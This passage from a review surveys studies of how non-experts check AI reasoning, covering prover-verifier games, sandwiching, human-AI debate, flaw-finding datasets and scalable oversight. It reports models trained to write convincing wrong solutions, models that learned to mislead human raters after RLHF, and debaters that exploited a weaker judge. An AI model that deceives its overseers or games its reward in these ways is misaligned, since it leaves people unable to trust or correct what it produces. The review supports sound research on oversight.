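A subquestion may presuppose something false. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, consider the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. The subquestion "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" assumes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. A reader checking the film may not think to check the year. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suggest first asking whether there was an Oscar in 1928. They tested this approach on AI models rather than people, and in their main results it changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.0 points compared with ordinary decomposition.

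Finally, every step can be true without the conclusion following. Suppose most members of a club are over 60, and most members play chess. A reader can confirm both facts from the membership list and still wrongly conclude that most of the members over 60 play chess. In a club of 100 with 51 members over 60 and 51 who play chess, as few as two might be both. Someone who checks each step separately won't catch this error, just as a student who checks only the algebra in a proof can miss that it proves the converse of the intended theorem.

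### Training a model to be easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker judge could check, without imposing a format. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, was then trained in two roles. Training rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers then added these solutions to the training data for a new verifier and repeated the cycle.

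The researchers also tested whether the solutions were easier for people to check by giving them to 75 contractors, who made nearly 16,000 judgments. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, it became very accurate, but people judged its solutions more slowly and made more mistakes. With the two-role training, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and people got better and faster at judging its solutions. It still ended up less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

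The same training also produced wrong solutions that were harder to catch. One calculates how many gallons of paint are needed to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It explains every step clearly but gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so its answer is to buy four gallons rather than three. People became worse at judging these solutions over successive rounds of training. However, that result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw solutions from the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

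These contractors were limited by time rather than knowledge. Most adults could check the paint calculation in a few minutes, but a patient could study a diagnosis all day without learning what harmless moles look like. Kirchner and colleagues also excluded four people who did no better than chance, and those may have been the closest to novices. When the researchers used a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions became nearly nonsensical. They suspect that a judge can be too weak for this method to work, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If the same is true of people, some readers may know too little for any rewriting to help.

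### People checking reasoning in different formats

A reasoning format can seem helpful to people even when it doesn't help them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, three of which are in the table. The pieces of reasoning averaged about four steps, and the researchers inserted an error into some of them.

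| | False alarms on sound reasoning | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then steps | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% |

People most often chose ordered subproblems as the best format for locating errors, but this format also had the most false alarms. If false doubts arose independently at each step, as in the ten-step model, the same rate per step would lead people to reject about 45% of sound ten-step chains. However, the false-alarm percentages are consistent with 5 out of 24 judgments for subproblems and 2 out of 26 for the plain chain, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The study gives little reason to think subproblems are worse than plain reasoning and no reason to think they are better.

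Putting reasoning into numbered steps also did little for the AI raters in *Justified or Just Convincing?* On grade-school mathematics, the raters became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever of the three models had written the solutions. On harder mathematics, the results were mixed. The raters did improve when the reasoning was rewritten to point out where it disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The paper also tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without any reasoning and 80.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

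Letting readers interact with the steps may work better. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked reasoning faster and more accurately with three interactive formats than with a plain chain of thought. In *ReTrace*, 18 people understood a model's reasoning better, and with less effort, when software grouped the trace into labelled phases. That experiment tested how well people could follow the model's strategy but did not test whether they noticed wrong answers.

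### Experts and non-experts repairing programs

Only one of these experiments compares people by expertise. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 programmers to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. The 11 experts could solve hard contest problems, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. Participants worked on either the original program or a version that an AI had split into small functions, with a description of what each one did.

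| | Original program repaired | Decomposed program repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Experts and non-experts both gained 33.3 points from decomposed programs, so there is no sign that expertise changed the size of the gain. With only 30 problems, though, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 16 points if the repairs are independent, so the study is too small to rule out a fairly large difference. Non-experts with decomposed programs did about as well as experts without them. Decomposition sped up non-experts more, by a factor of 3.3 compared with 2.4 for experts.

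The decomposed versions sometimes made an omission visible. One program had a separate function for each of two special cases, and people who saw the two side by side quickly realised that a third was missing.

How the AI split the program also mattered, and people were poor at recognising a good split. When they compared two versions without repairing them, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples of how repairs had gone. Asking users which format they prefer may therefore be a bad way to choose one.

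Repairing a program is also easier in one respect than judging an answer. Participants knew the program was faulty and had sample cases to test it on, so they didn't have to decide whether to accept it. The study therefore can't show whether decomposition makes people reject more wrong answers or doubt more right ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their non-experts were more skilled than novice programmers, and that they did not test the subtle errors people tend to overlook. No study seems to have directly tested whether decomposed reasoning brings true novices closer to experts in judging whether an AI's answer is right.

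## Non-experts overseeing AI systems that know more than they do

AI safety researchers study an extreme form of the novice's problem. They expect AI systems to outperform every available expert at some tasks, leaving nobody able to check the answers. They use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that could still let people judge such systems reliably. These methods are hard to test because nobody can tell whether an overseer judged the AI correctly without knowing whether the AI was right.

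### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task at which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who grade the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting medical literature, and doctors would then assess the advice. If a method kept passing such tests, researchers would have some reason to trust it where no specialists exist.

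Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version of this kind of oversight with an early Anthropic chatbot. Participants could question the chatbot however they liked before answering 100 four-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. The researchers used answer keys in place of specialists.

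| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than either the model or people working alone. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best one from each because that person, without help, scored far above the others (84% and 89%). They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not get.

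The model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, the group's weighted vote reached maximum confidence on 84 questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use.

### People and models that know different things

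In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset had the same pattern. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, we might expect longer conversations to produce better answers. The researchers suggest that people instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. Hard questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless.

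A rough calculation supports their suggestion. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as participants did alone. If they keep the answers they know and copy a model that is right on 57.2% of the others, they will score:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

The real figure was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people's knowledge is unrelated to the model's. But the calculation shows that people could have done this well without judging any of the model's reasoning.

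This advantage shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same strategy would score about 94%, which is 4 points more than the model instead of 18. If the model also knew everything its overseers knew, the advantage would disappear.

On the story questions, the same calculation predicts about 72% accuracy, and people scored 76.8%. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. Some participants asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, and this checking may have helped them.

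### Questions that overseers know almost nothing about

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, discussed them with a model and answered again. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. (The paper names GPT-4 as the model in one place and GPT-3.5 in another. Both are very old.)

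Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. Their questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's mistakes. The researchers warn that this tactic would fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

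Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, much as people in the entrance-exam experiment did with explanations for and against. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvements did not differ detectably.

In the second study, people had much more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the freelancers also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

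After doing their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. This happened even among people promised $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. A false argument usually contains some true statements, and a reader who confirms those may mistakenly feel surer of the conclusion. Another possibility is that GPT-4 tended to be wrong on questions where easily found web pages were misleading. To test which explanation is right, a large group would need to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

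Ten people worked without any AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

### Debates in front of human judges

In *debate*, the best-known proposal for scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone will hear about it from the opposing AI. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is correct half the time.

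Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran similar experiments with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. They used statements about little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

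| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific topics, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Scientific topics, weighted vote of several judges after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

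The comparison makes debate look better than it should, however, because few people would consult an adviser that is wrong half the time. The study's figures imply that people accepted 84% of the single adviser's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an adviser that chose its own answers, they would do as well as the debate judges once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a frontier model that simply gave its own answer and reasons.

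The results on scientific topics are also weaker than they appear from the 16-point gain. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people answering correctly after the debate, which is not clearly better than chance. Accuracy before the debate was low because many judges had been chosen for their false beliefs. The researchers wrote the statements and no domain experts verified them, so the study lacks the expert check that sandwiching depends on.

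Debate did not reliably help AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of the same model discussed a debate as a panel, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% on the COVID-19 claims, outperforming the human judges. Replacing the non-expert with an AI judge helps with some models and tasks and hurts with others.

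### Test material with known errors

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, as the novice in the ten-step model often did by doubting a sound step. To test whether an oversight method exposes real flaws, researchers need wrong solutions whose errors experts have already marked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five sets of such solutions in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and Lojban, and measured how well experts judged some of the material.

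| | Sound material accepted | Flawed material rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs, one programmer | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Surgery, majority of three clinicians | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| Lojban, one expert | 98.8% | 86.7% |
| Law, one lawyer | 96.4% | 81.6% |
| Hard medical exam questions, one clinician | 91.9% | 44.4% |

Experts judged whole solutions for the programs and the medical exam questions, and single sentences for the rest.

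On the exam questions, clinicians accepted more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers, although they could search online and typically spent 29 minutes on each question. Almost all the AI models tested did better. The questions were chosen because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong, and most of the clinicians were British doctors answering American questions, so this rate doesn't measure how often doctors miss errors in ordinary practice. Still, a qualified doctor judging such an answer is in much the same position as a lay reader.

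The experts clearly beat every model tested only in Lojban. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experts may have since lost that lead. Once models overtake the experts, researchers can no longer treat a single expert's verdict as the truth. The correct answer then has to come from several experts working together, a machine check, or experts who wrote the question and know where they put the mistake.

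### What happens when non-experts' ratings train the model

Developers also use people's ratings to train models, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Steyvers and colleagues warned that this may teach models to be convincing even when they are wrong.

In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser persuaded people 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. A model trained on those verdicts would have some incentive to find the right answer, but a much stronger one to argue persuasively whenever it couldn't find it.

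Explanations may make raters more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved logic puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy but not their confidence. Their confidence rose when they then saw its explanation, with no further gain in accuracy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), models were no better at their tasks, but people who checked their programs made mistakes 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the ratings caused the problem. Kirchner and colleagues found a more hopeful effect of training when they rewarded solutions that a weaker judge could check, although they used an answer key to identify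 the correct solutions during training.

A developer can't test a way of displaying reasoning on specialists and then use it to collect ratings from crowdworkers, because the same display could improve one group's ratings and corrupt the other's. Testing it on crowdworkers and then using it with specialists is just as serious a mistake. Bowman and colleagues found that people with ordinary knowledge gained from using a chatbot, but the two participants they excluded had already outscored the chatbot's best result without it and might have gained nothing.

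### Specialists, critics and proof checkers

Non-experts struggle to judge whole answers, so one response is to send each hard step to someone who can judge it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that splits a question into subtasks and asks people about the ones where the AI's confidence is below 80%. Another AI then combines all the answers. A company could extend this by sending legal steps to lawyers and medical steps to doctors.

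Such a system can only send experts the steps it flags as doubtful. The expert in the ten-step model spots 80% of flawed steps and wrongly doubts 1% of sound ones. Suppose the AI sends this expert two of the ten steps, and when a chain has a flawed step, it is among those two 60% of the time. The expert will then reject 49% of flawed chains and 2% of sound ones, compared with 82% and 10% after reading all ten steps. This saves four fifths of the expert's work and avoids most of the false alarms, but it lets through about half of the flawed chains. Nobody checks whether the AI split the question into steps properly.

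AI critics, which point out possible flaws, could help non-experts use their time better. In an early experiment described in *FindTheFlaws*, people who read AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But anyone can compare a summary with its source. A lay reader who is told that a diagnosis overlooks a rare disease has to decide whether to trust the critic, just as they had to decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 result in which debate between AI systems helped a weaker AI acting as judge only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

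Developers are nonetheless likely to depend on AI critics. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect oversight to get harder as the gap between AI and overseer widens, so they do not intend to rely on people alone to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production.

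Machine checking, such as Lean's, removes most of the need for trust, but only where it applies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar limit on training that rewards each step of a model's work. The evidence for this training comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often verify the steps, but much of what AI agents do can't be verified this way.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If so, the hardest disagreements will be about premises. A proof checker can confirm that a diagnosis follows from the stated facts about a disease, but someone still has to find out whether those facts are true.

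### The case for optimism

Non-experts can be useful without matching experts. In these experiments, they usually accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, and combining many weak judgments can produce a strong one if their errors are independent. For example, if 25 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority will be right about 85% of the time. The weighted votes on scientific topics also beat individual judges.

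But people who consult the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, voting raised accuracy on the exam questions by 9 points when people worked alone and by less than 3 when they all used the chatbot. People using the chatbot had less room to improve, but shared errors would also reduce the gain. On the stories, where people could look up the chatbot's quotations, voting still added 9 points. Voting is therefore likely to help most when people can check the AI's answers independently.

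Developers can also choose overseers by how well they perform. The two best unaided researchers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues got nearly 90% right on law, surgery and Lojban, where most participants had no professional background. Skill at finding and weighing evidence seems to have made up for much of the missing knowledge. A developer could look for such people using test questions whose answers it already knows, then give them days rather than minutes to review a small sample of an AI's work.

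Finally, training can improve the arguments that judges hear. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models through debate made them less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. They also cite one in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. Whether truth wins a debate depends partly on the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Better methods can lower the first rate, but the second has to be measured in the people who will do the checking.
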